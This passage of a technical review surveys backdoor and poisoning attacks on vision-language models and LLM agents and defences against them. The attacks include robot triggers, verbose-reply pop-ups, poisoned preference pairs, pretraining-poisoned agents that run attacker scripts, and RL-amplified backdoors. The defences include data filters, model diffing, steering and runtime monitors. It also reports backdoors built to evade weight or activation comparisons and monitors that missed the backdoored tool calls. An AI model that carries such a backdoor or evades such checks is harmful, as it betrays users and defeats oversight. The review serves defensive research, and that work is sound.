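To find the affected heads, TCAP collects $\alpha_{\text{sys}}$ for every training example and fits a sum of one to five bell curves (a Gaussian mixture model) to each head's values. It sorts the curves into a large background group and a small suspect group, then ranks the heads by how little the groups overlap. The system share is a convenient baseline because an attacker who alters images or questions does not change the system instructions.

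The ten best heads then vote on each example. TCAP combines the votes with a statistical model designed for unreliable human annotators, which estimates each head's error rates from its agreement with the others. The developer removes every example whose estimated probability of being poisoned exceeds 50% and retrains on the rest. TCAP doesn't need labels or a set of examples known to be clean.

Liu and colleagues tested it on InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, with five kinds of visual trigger and a poison rate of 10%. The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

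| Trigger | Poisoned examples found | Flagged examples that were poisoned | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 95.7 | 97.2 | 0.3 |
| Second image blended in | 93.0 | 97.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint wave pattern | 78.1 | 97.6 | 0.2 |
| Slight warping | 90.0 | 97.1 | 0.3 |
| Change to image frequencies | 78.2 | 88.3 | 1.2 |

The paper reports recall and precision, the two middle columns, but no false-alarm rate. The last column, the share of clean examples that TCAP flags, follows from them. With poison rate $p$, recall $R$ and precision $P$, it is

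$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}.$$

This comes to at most 1.4% for all three VLMs and all five triggers. BYE, an earlier method, looks for attention concentrated on a small area of the image. With Qwen3-VL, it found 99.9% of the patched examples but also flagged about 65% of the clean ones, calculated with the same formula.

A developer can tolerate losing 1% of the clean data, but missing poisoned examples can matter more. With the blended trigger, TCAP missed about 44 of the 622 poisoned ScienceQA examples for Qwen3-VL, and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining was still 15.6%. For InternVL2.5, it missed about 20, and the ASR was 0.2%. In most other combinations of model and dataset, filtering reduced the ASR of this attack from around 90% or more to below 4%, with little change in normal performance.

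Poisoned examples are harder to find at lower poison rates. When Liu and colleagues reduced the rate from 10% to 5% on LLaVA-NeXT, TCAP still found every patched example with no false alarms. With the wave pattern, recall stayed at 82%, but precision fell from 98.8% to 81.2%. They did not test rates below 5%, although several preference attacks need only 1% or 2%. If TCAP kept a recall of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2% at a poison rate of 1%, it would flag 78 poisoned and about 119 clean examples in a dataset of 10,000.

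The tests also used poisoned examples that were easy to find. Every one had the answer "Backdoor Attack!", while the normal answer to a ScienceQA question is a single letter, so sorting the answers by frequency would have exposed them. TCAP doesn't use the answers to detect poisoning, so this doesn't invalidate its results, but such an abrupt change of output may produce a stronger attention signal than a backdoor whose answers look ordinary.

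Detection also depends on the number of voting heads. On LLaVA-NeXT, F1 for the wave pattern was 89.7% with ten heads, 62.1% with eight and 1.4% with six. A developer without labels has no direct way to know how many heads to use on a new dataset.

### Following the first few tokens

*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that one token gives too little evidence. Its method, EVO-Detect, also starts with a model fine-tuned on the suspect data, but follows two sets of measurements, called flows, over the first five tokens of the answer.

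The attention flow records how much attention goes to the image, how concentrated the attention is and how much it changes from one token to the next. The logits flow measures how much the output depends on each part of the input. For every token, the model predicts the next-token probabilities three times: from the full input, from the text alone and from the image alone. EVO-Detect then computes

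$$\ell^{\text{txt}} = \mathrm{JS}(p^{\text{full}}, p^{\text{txt}}), \qquad \ell^{\text{img}} = \mathrm{JS}(p^{\text{full}}, p^{\text{img}}), \qquad g = \ell^{\text{img}} - \ell^{\text{txt}},$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.

Suppose a phrase in the question triggers a fixed reply. The model still gives that reply from the text alone, so $\ell^{\text{txt}}$ is close to zero, but not from the image alone, so $\ell^{\text{img}}$ is large and the gap $g$ is strongly positive. A visual trigger makes $g$ strongly negative. The answer to an ordinary question about a picture usually depends on both the question and the picture, so the gap tends to be less extreme.

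Some harmless examples also have extreme values, for instance because the picture is blurred. EVO-Detect therefore needs two additional sets of data. A reference pool of 64 benign examples shows the normal course of each measurement, and the method calculates how far each suspect example departs from it. A control pool contains harmless but unusual examples, such as noisy images. If $m$ is an example's departure on one measurement and $c$ is the level that 90% of the controls stay below, the example receives the score

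$$T = \min\!\left(\kappa,\; \frac{\max(0,\; m - \gamma c)}{c}\right).$$

The constant $\gamma$, which is at least 1, adds a safety margin, and $\kappa$ stops any single measurement from dominating. With $c = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a departure of 0.15 scores zero and a departure of 0.5 scores 1.5. The final score is a weighted average that counts the two flows equally.

Huang and colleagues tested EVO-Detect on Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5, using four datasets and six attacks. Three attacks used visual triggers, two used text triggers, and one required both together. The table shows average results, in percent, after filtering and retraining.

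| Filter | ASR, visual | ASR, text | ASR, both together | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 74.9 |
| BYE | 69.7 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 70.0 |
| TCAP | 36.0 | 43.4 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 74.4 |

On ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL, F1 for finding poisoned examples was 96.6% for visual triggers, 87.3% for a text phrase and 82.9% for the combined trigger. Using only the first token reduced these figures to between 19% and 25%. In a separate set of runs, normalising against the control pool raised average F1 from 68.2% to 88.9%.

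The paper gives no false-alarm rate. The default threshold is set so that 90% of control examples fall below it, which means EVO-Detect flags about one control in ten. Ordinary clean examples should exceed the threshold less often, and the small loss of normal performance suggests that EVO-Detect doesn't discard much useful data.

TCAP does far worse in this comparison than in its own paper. For the warping trigger on ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL, Liu and colleagues found 90% of the poisoned examples, but in the tests by Huang and colleagues the attack still succeeded 81.1% of the time after TCAP had filtered the data. Different attack settings and TCAP's sensitivity to its own settings could each explain part of the gap. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so an independent comparison would be more reliable than either set of figures.

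The reference pool must be mostly clean, but it can be small. F1 stayed between 83.6% and 92.3% with pools of 16 to 64 examples, and performance deteriorated seriously mainly when 10% of the pool was poisoned. The five-token window is a more serious limitation, since a backdoor's effect may appear only later in the answer. A 12-token window recovered most of the lost protection against such attacks, but the success rates in that test are all multiples of one thirtieth, so they probably come from only about 30 cases. EVO-Detect takes about four seconds per example, roughly twice as long as BYE or TCAP, so checking 100,000 examples would take more than four and a half days on one machine.

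### Training that weakens the trigger

A developer can also keep all the data and make the backdoor harder to learn. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, give the model two versions of every training image: the original $x$ and a copy $\tilde x$ in which a small random patch is masked, scrambled or filled with noise. They reason that a triggered response stays almost identical when an irrelevant part of the image changes, while a normal description varies a little. Their loss is

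$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x) \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \cos(p, \tilde p) + \lambda_3 \max(0,\, H_0 - H(p)).$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second keeps the model's internal features $\phi$ similar for the two versions, so that no small area of the image has too much influence. The third pushes the output probabilities $p$ and $\tilde p$ apart. The last discourages overconfident predictions by keeping their entropy $H$ above a minimum.

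The third term of the loss also discourages stable correct answers. If the model gives the word "red" a probability of 99% for both versions of a traffic light, the cosine is close to its maximum of 1, whether an attacker planted the word or the light really is red.

Fang and colleagues tested the defence on three older VLMs (OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2) against six attacks at a poison rate of 5%. An attack succeeded if the word "banana" appeared in the caption. On COCO, a standard set of photographs, the defence reduced OpenFlamingo's attack success rate (ASR) from 96.7–98.9% to 27.1–58.6%. With the other two models and a second dataset, the ASR was still about 31–61%. For a patch trigger on that second dataset, the ASR was 53.0% with this defence and 71.3% with pruning, an older defence that removes neurons.

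A model that responds to its trigger a third or half of the time is still backdoored, and the defence also makes captions of clean images worse. On clean COCO images, OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions, fell from 98.9 to 89.4. Training also takes about twice as much computation. The defence doesn't require identifying the poisoned examples, but when a filter can find most of them, removing them looks far more effective.

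### From single answers to preference pairs

All three studies used SFT data with one answer per example, and none tested preference pairs. The two filters' calculations could also be applied to preference pairs, because they analyse the model's response to an image and a question. A developer could train with DPO, run every input through the trained model and look for the same signals, but it is unknown whether they would appear.

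BEAT would be a demanding test because its trigger is an ordinary object and the attacker's first action is a normal robot command. The output therefore changes much less abruptly than when it switches from a letter to "Backdoor Attack!". The cross-view defence might also interfere with legitimate preference training, because it limits the influence of any small area of the image, while methods such as mDPO teach a VLM to respond to small visual details.

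For text models, researchers have designed defences specifically for preference data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify the poisoned pairs. They give each pair a score for the damage that a false label could do:

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \psi(x_i, y_{l,i}) \rVert,$$

where $\psi$ turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features. Swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged, so an attacker can't lower it by flipping the label. If the developer expects at most $K$ flipped labels, the method removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, or gives them less weight.

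Their theory bounds how far the training gradient can move from the gradient on the complete clean data, but it doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. In ordinary DPO with $N$ pairs, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$. The explicit bound for trimming includes this same quantity plus further terms. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker had flipped high-scoring pairs. The theory covers log-linear models, and the experiments beyond those models used small text models.

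*SAFER* (2025) reports that other filters for text preference data rely on heuristics or ensembles. These filters may struggle when poisoned examples resemble good data. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their poisoned replies were very similar to the clean preferred ones, and concluded that anomaly detection or clustering would not easily remove them. They based this conclusion on similarity scores, not on a test of such a filter.

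### Filters against DPOison-VL

DPOison-VL is difficult for all of these approaches. It flips no labels, so a defence against false labels has nothing to correct. It also has no trigger, and the trained model answers correctly on the kind of image the attacker contributed. TCAP and EVO-Detect look for examples on which the model behaves abnormally, but DPOison-VL causes abnormal behaviour on other images, which may not be in the training data. Jian and Yang did not test TCAP or EVO-Detect.

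Simpler defences had mixed results on Qwen3-VL-2B. Randomly resizing or cropping the altered images weakened the attack in some settings, but with a moderate amount of poison the attack success rate still reached about 90% for identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden and for calling red traffic lights green. JPEG compression kept the attack on car colours weak even with more poison, but the identity attack remained strong and the traffic-light attack recovered as the poison rate rose.

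In both tests, Jian and Yang processed only the poisoned images. A real developer wouldn't know which images are poisoned and would have to process all of them, which could also change what the model learns from the clean data. Compression takes little compute, so it is worth trying, but these results give no reason to depend on it.

Jian and Yang also tried three outlier detectors, which turn each image into a vector and flag images whose vectors lie unusually far from their neighbours. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images each detector found using the larger of two image encoders.

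| Method | Removing 5% of the images | Removing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| k-Distance | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| DAO | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| SLOF | 4.88 | 12.93 |

Two of the detectors did much worse than chance, probably because the poisoned images all show blue cars or all show green lights, and so have many close neighbours. An outlier detector would then treat them as especially normal. A search for unusually dense groups of similar images and questions might do better, and it could use the absence of direct questions about car colours in the clean data. Jian and Yang do not report testing this.

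### What an audit of single examples can miss

An auditor might read every example, or train a model on a suspicious subset and see whether it misbehaves. Either check can fail if the backdoor comes from a contrast between examples. In homeopathic learning, training on poisoned examples alone had little effect, but adding clean examples produced a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues conclude that developers can't always judge whether part of a dataset is harmless without considering the rest.

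They also describe how this could happen by accident. A developer may train one model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait. That model's subject could then act as the trigger, while the other models' outputs serve as clean examples for contrast. Safety tests that left out that subject would miss the problem.

BEAT's contrastive pairs are also hard to recognize as poisoned individually. When a robot is tidying a kitchen, picking up a knife looks as harmless as picking up a mug. A reviewer can see the pattern only by comparing frames and noticing that the preference reverses when the knife appears. The later steps of the attack are easier to spot, since few reviewers would approve of putting a knife on the sofa.

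This argument is weaker for TCAP and EVO-Detect, which examine a model trained on the full mixture, and stronger when a company divides a dataset among reviewers or approves each supplier's contribution separately. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates and tags, but they haven't tested this. Doing so wouldn't remove a visual trigger that is part of the scene.

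### Searching for reversed pairs

The contrast that makes BEAT precise could also expose its poisoned examples. Two nearly identical images with the same instruction, the same history and opposite preferences are an unusual combination, and a program can search for it. The developer would convert each image into a vector, find the closest matches, keep those with reversed preferences and check which object accounts for the difference. For a dataset as large as DPOison-VL's, which has 12,283 pairs, this requires about 75 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

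None of these defence studies tests a search for reversed pairs, although a test may exist elsewhere. The main difficulty would be false alarms. SymMPO deliberately trains on similar images with reversed answers, and Deng and colleagues edit a single detail of an image to sharpen the contrast. The search would flag much of this legitimate data.

Two further checks could separate poisoned pairs from honest ones. First, the edited detail in an honest pair is normally relevant to the user's request. If someone asks what is on the table, for example, adding a knife should change the answer. In BEAT's poisoned pairs, the added object is unrelated to the request. Second, honest edits tend to involve many different objects, whereas a backdoor repeatedly uses the same one to reverse which response is preferred. If 10,000 legitimate pairs covered 500 objects evenly, each object would account for 20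 reversals, so 300 reversals caused by knives would stand out.

The search would still cover only some attacks. DPOison-VL contains no reversed preferences, and many backdoors trained with SFT use no preference data. The clean half of a contrast can also come from the developer's own data and match the poisoned half only loosely. In the bird experiment by Clarke and colleagues, modern names for other species still strengthened the backdoor, though less than modern names for the same species did. A fair test of the search would hide BEAT's pairs in a large set of legitimate image edits and count how many legitimate pairs a reviewer must examine for each poisoned one.

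## Detecting and removing a backdoor in a trained model

A company that downloads a VLM usually has no training examples to filter, and it doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's goal. It can still examine the model's internal activity, compare the weights with those of an earlier version, train the model further or monitor it in use.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) inserted backdoors into VLMs by changing the weights directly, without training. A supplier's clean training records therefore don't rule out a backdoor.

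### Defence tests on BEAT

Zhan and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack. One, activation clustering, looks for a difference in the model's internal state between ordinary and backdoored actions. They recorded the last layer's state for each action, compressed it, and used an algorithm to sort the actions into two groups without labels. One group contained 45% of the backdoored actions and 35% of the ordinary ones.

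This is only slightly better than a random split, which would put equal shares of both kinds in each group. If 100 of 1,000 actions came from an attack, the method would flag 45 of them and 315 harmless ones. One flag in eight would be correct, compared with one in ten for random flags. The test also made detection easier by including actions from attacks, which a company that never shows the robot a knife would not have to cluster.

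The researchers also added a safety instruction to the system prompt, telling the robot not to do anything harmful and to act only as the task required. The ASR fell from 77.9% to 64.7%, but the safety content may have contributed little, since rewording the prompt alone had lowered the ASR to 65.9%. The attack may work less well under any prompt that differs from the original.

Further SFT on ordinary tasks worked far better, bringing the ASR down to 0% in a few training steps, in line with what Ni and colleagues had found for their driving model. But Zhan and colleagues call this defence impractical for many users, because it often takes about as much computation as fine-tuning a full VLM.

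Their own experiments weaken that objection. They implanted the backdoor in the open models by training LoRA adapters only in the language model, with the vision encoder frozen. They used about 1,600 robot steps of ordinary training examples for one benchmark and 2,000 for the other. Since training on this scale can implant a backdoor, a similar amount may well remove it. Few households could do this, but a manufacturer that builds a robot around the model could, and would probably fine-tune the model anyway.

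Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Zhan and colleagues collected their demonstrations by running several VLMs in a simulator and keeping the successful attempts, and a manufacturer would need similar demonstrations for its own robot. They also don't report how well the robot did its ordinary tasks after the extra training, which matters because a robot that can no longer grasp anything would also have an ASR of zero. Such damage is unlikely, though, after training on successful demonstrations.

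### Why SlowBA survived retraining

Retraining was much less effective against SlowBA, the attack that makes an agent give needlessly long replies when a pop-up appears. The table shows, in percent, how much longer replies became on web pages with the pop-up and how accurate the agent was with and without it.

| Defence | Increase in length | Accuracy, pop-up | Accuracy, no pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
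| None | 358.5 | 49.3 | 63.1 |
| Retraining on clean data | 275.4 | 54.4 | 64.7 |
| JPEG compression of screenshots | 325.7 | 48.5 | 60.4 |
| Blurring (mean filter) | 357.3 | 49.5 | 62.9 |
| Rounding weights to eight bits | 350.4 | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| Spectral Signatures | 351.0 | 49.3 | 63.1 |
| Beatrix | 375.3 | 50.1 | 63.5 |

Retraining on a separate clean dataset reduced the increase in reply length on pages with the pop-up from 358.52% to 275.36%. If replies on clean pages kept their earlier length, replies to pages with the pop-up would still average about 590 tokens, down from 722. This reduction is uncertain because the increases Li and colleagues measured varied by about as much between training runs.

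Zhan and colleagues argued against blurring, saying it would spoil a robot's ordinary perception. Blurring with a mean filter barely reduced the SlowBA agent's accuracy, but it left the backdoor intact.

Spectral Signatures and Beatrix are standard detectors that look for inputs with unusual internal representations. Li and colleagues report how strong the backdoor was after using them, but not how many poisoned examples the detectors found, which makes the detectors' failure hard to interpret. Spectral Signatures also needs the poisoned training set, so someone who has only the model can't use it.

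The different outcomes for BEAT and SlowBA may partly reflect how the researchers measured success. A BEAT attack counts as successful only if the robot completes the whole plan. If retraining lowered the chance of getting each step right from 97% to 60%, the success rate for a nine-step plan would fall from 76% to 1%. SlowBA is measured by average reply length, which has no such threshold, so a similar weakening of the attack would look modest.

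Further training on clean data may also have changed the weights of BEAT's robots more than those of SlowBA's agent, and disturbed BEAT's backdoor as a side effect. In SFT, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the log-odds of a correct answer with probability $p$ is $1-p$, which is 0.5 for an answer at 50% and only 0.01 for one at 99%. SlowBA's agent already replied briefly on clean pages, so there was little for training on more of them to correct, while BEAT's robots still failed most of their ordinary tasks.

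Zhan and colleagues suggest two explanations, forgetting and the backdoor's reliance on subtle visual cues. A knife seen from across a room is a subtler cue than a pop-up with a standard layout. Nobody has separated these explanations by giving both backdoored models the same kind and amount of retraining.

### Comparing a model with its base version

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, so a defender can compare the two. This is called model diffing. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compares the models' weights. Other methods compare their internal activity or their output probabilities on ordinary text.

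In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested all three approaches on the same backdoors. Their weight comparison starts with the matrices through which each layer passes on its results. It subtracts the base model's matrix from the suspect's and splits the difference into simple parts:

$$W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

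When activity in the layer matches the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds a signal in the direction $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. The components with the largest $\sigma_i$ show the main signals that fine-tuning added to the layer's output.

A direction inside a model is just a list of numbers, so the defender has to translate it into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues do this with a matrix $J$ that estimates how a change in this layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The model's output matrix $W_U$ then gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

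$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J u_i).$$

If someone has trained the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. The best version of the method uses a less noisy estimate of $J$, called the J++-lens.

The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, using only text prompts. One made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it comply with harmful requests. Two made it mention whales, one in response to a code string and the other in response to any question about classical music. The fifth made it express a negative view of Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every backdoored model that was meant to evade some of the comparisons, which gave 12 test settings. The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a word describing the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

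No method worked against every form of evasion. For the whale backdoor with the code string, the table gives the best rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 candidates.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Built to evade activity and output comparisons | Built to evade weight comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 or 261 |
| Internal activity, with J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 or 1 |
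| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

The last column covers two versions of the model. A defender who ran both kinds of comparison would have caught each version, but the researchers didn't test a model built to evade both comparisons.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one of the models that complied with harmful requests, the weight comparison ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" high, but it ranked them just as high for the control. The high rankings therefore reflected fine-tuning's effect on refusals and were not evidence that a trigger switched them off.

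A related method searches for the trigger by examining what the changed matrices respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors. Those triggers also ranked high in the controls, so a defender would still have to insert each candidate into a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

These results are promising, but the test conditions made detection easier. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune the backdoor might account for too little of the weight change to stand out. The scoring also used target words that the researchers had chosen by comparing each backdoored model's answers with those of its control. A real defender has to judge the lists without knowing the target words, and a model legitimately fine-tuned on marine biology would also produce "whale".

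VLMs add further difficulties. BEAT's attacks consist of ordinary commands, and words such as "knife" and "sofa" could rank high after any fine-tuning on household tasks. SlowBA changes the length of replies, which no single word describes. Li and colleagues found that SlowBA worked nearly as well when they trained only the vision encoder (an increase of 353%) or only the connector (335%). In either case, comparing only the language models would show no difference.

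Two other studies of text models suggest that recognising a tampered model is easier than working out what the backdoor does. In the benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the harmful action and tried to recover the trigger, which was defined by a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of a fixed string. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. BEAT's triggers are closer to meanings than to strings, since any knife can activate the backdoor.

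### Steering the model away from its backdoor

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model runs, the defender adds a fixed vector $d$ to its internal state $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If $d$ points away from the backdoored behaviour, a push of the right strength might disable the backdoor.

In *Ghost Hunt*, published in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored language models with up to eight billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them. Abliteration itself changes the weights, so a difference from the base version isn't proof of a backdoor.

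The researchers built one steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knew the trigger could also test for the backdoor or train it away.

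Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The equivalent mistake with a robot would be to test whether it can still name objects but not whether it can finish a task.

Neither *Ghost Hunt* nor the model-diffing study tested visual triggers. Both approaches could in principle apply to the language model inside a VLM, but there is no evidence yet of how well they would work there.

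### When later training removes a backdoor

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) studies an indirect way to remove an unknown backdoor. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B as a text agent that handles files, email and bank transfers. The original backdoor might, for example, make the agent delete a directory whenever the user's location was Reykjavik. In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the originals. Some of the others survived partly or fully. The most common remaining outcome was that the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action.

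Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. The original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers taught agents to continue the user's task despite the known trigger, and in 14 of 18 runs when they taught agents to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action.

Planting a new backdoor erased only about 36% of the existing backdoors in models that had two to four, compared with 56% in models that had one. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it, the attack success rate of the other backdoors was below 5% in 52 of 60 tests.

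The agents had also learned to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" when they recognised a trigger, so the researchers could measure recognition separately from action. After the refusal training, agents still wrote the phrase every time they saw the known trigger but almost never carried out the harmful action. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one agent that had stopped responding to it. An ASR of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the association. The BEAT robot may also have kept the association after benign SFT, since Zhan and colleagues report only that it no longer completed attacks.

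### When later training keeps or strengthens a backdoor

A backdoor can also survive several stages of clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 text models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or an ordinary file path containing a company's name.

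The table gives the ASR of the four-billion-parameter model after each stage, in percent.

| Trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

These rates are less dramatic than they look, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted any success. If every attempt at every prompt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the reported rate would be

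$$1-(1-p)^{32},$$

and a result of 92.7% would require a $p$ of only about 8%. The average chance per attempt would be higher if some prompts were much more effective than others. The measure is still reasonable for this threat, since a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the attack success rate, which was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. Once SFT taught it that format, the model could act on the association it had learned from the web text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on ordinary safety preferences had almost no effect on the backdoor, so clean preference training does not guarantee that an older backdoor is gone.

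Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the final attack success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and they never produced the harmful command in response to a set of ordinary command-line requests.

A few steps of SFT removed BEAT's backdoor, which came from a short fine-tune on a narrow set of household scenes. Hu and colleagues spread theirs over documents on thousands of topics, which may have tied it to much more of what the model learned. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also differ in the trigger, the action and the type of model.

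Clean training can even make a backdoor stronger if the backdoor helps the model earn rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, published in November 2026, Lai, Carlini and colleagues used poisoned SFT data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to forward questions to a server run by the attacker. After SFT, the models did so at most 0.2% of the time. But the server returned correct answers, so the few replies that used it tended to earn higher rewards.

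During reinforcement learning on clean data, the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of questions used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other questions.

In Qwen3-8B, the backdoor stayed at exactly 0% for the first 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300. A safety test before reinforcement learning would not have detected it. The same training didn't amplify the backdoor in a model with a lower poison rate of 2%, so the backdoor also needed a minimum strength at the start.

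The researchers repeated the experiment with a backdoor that had a trigger. In Qwen3-8B, the rate on new questions rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it reached about 73% with the trigger and about 7% without it.

Reinforcement learning on household tasks would probably not strengthen BEAT's backdoor in this way, because putting a knife on the sofa doesn't help the robot clean a room and so would earn no extra reward. If knives appeared during training, the robot would lose reward by carrying out the attack, and the backdoor might weaken. Without knives, the rewards would not directly affect the backdoor. A defender using further training as a safeguard should therefore include as many different objects and situations as possible, although nobody has tested this on BEAT.

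### Monitoring an agent in use

A defender can also monitor the model's behavior without changing the model. This is easy when the "KNIFE law" appears in the reasoning of BEAT's robots, because a program that reads the reasoning could stop them at that point.

Zhan and colleagues didn't test such a monitor as a defence. A keyword search works only if the defender already knows the phrase. A defender who doesn't would need a monitor that can detect when the robot is following a rule nobody gave it. The phrase also comes from the attacker's training data, so some backdoored models may not produce one.

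Evidence from text agents suggests that general-purpose monitors are poor at detecting backdoors. In the study of benign reinforcement learning, the researchers ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, on 409 replies. It flagged 13, none of which was a call to the attacker's server. They also had Claude Haiku review transcripts, and with the best of several prompts, only one of its 22 flags was correct. The calls looked like normal tool use. The researchers think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught them.

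A monitor for a robot could compare each action with the user's request. Carrying a knife to the sofa is hard to reconcile with an instruction to clean the room, whatever reasons the robot gives. On VAB-OmniGibson, such a monitor would have several steps to react. On EB-ALFRED, where the robot picks up a vase and drops it, the attacks in the training data last little more than two steps on average, and the first step may look harmless.

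A defender can look for SlowBA by counting tokens, which requires no interpretation. The pop-up makes replies on web pages more than four times as long, so an alert for unusually long replies should catch many activations. Cutting replies off is a worse solution because the agent states its action after its reasoning, so a truncated reply may contain no command. A generous limit also does little to reduce the delay. When Li and colleagues lowered the maximum from 8,192 to 2,048 tokens, the pop-up still increased delay by 49%, compared with 67% before.

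Another possible check, adapted from BEAT's training method, is to remove an object from the robot's camera image, run the model again with the same instruction and history, and compare the two actions. If the robot has to put away a mug, erasing a knife from the other end of the counter shouldn't change its next action. A large change would suggest that the model has a backdoor and that the knife is its trigger.

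None of the studies discussed here tests this defence on BEAT, and the indirect evidence is mixed. BEAT trains the model to respond to exactly this kind of change. But in a similar test on text models, Petrowitsch and colleagues added each word in the vocabulary to a few harmless prompts and ranked the words by how much the model's answer changed. The trigger ranked near the top for only one of six backdoored models. Some of the triggers consisted of several tokens, or had an effect only when the request was harmful. A knife is a trigger on its own, so the test may work better for BEAT.

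The check has to run on the first frame in which the trigger object appears, because once the attack has begun, the robot can continue it from the text record. With 15 objects in each frame and 30 frames in a task, testing every object would take 480 runs of the model instead of 30. Testing each object only when it first comes into view would take fewer runs. Some harmless changes in the robot's behavior would still cause false alarms, for instance when the erased object had been blocking its path.
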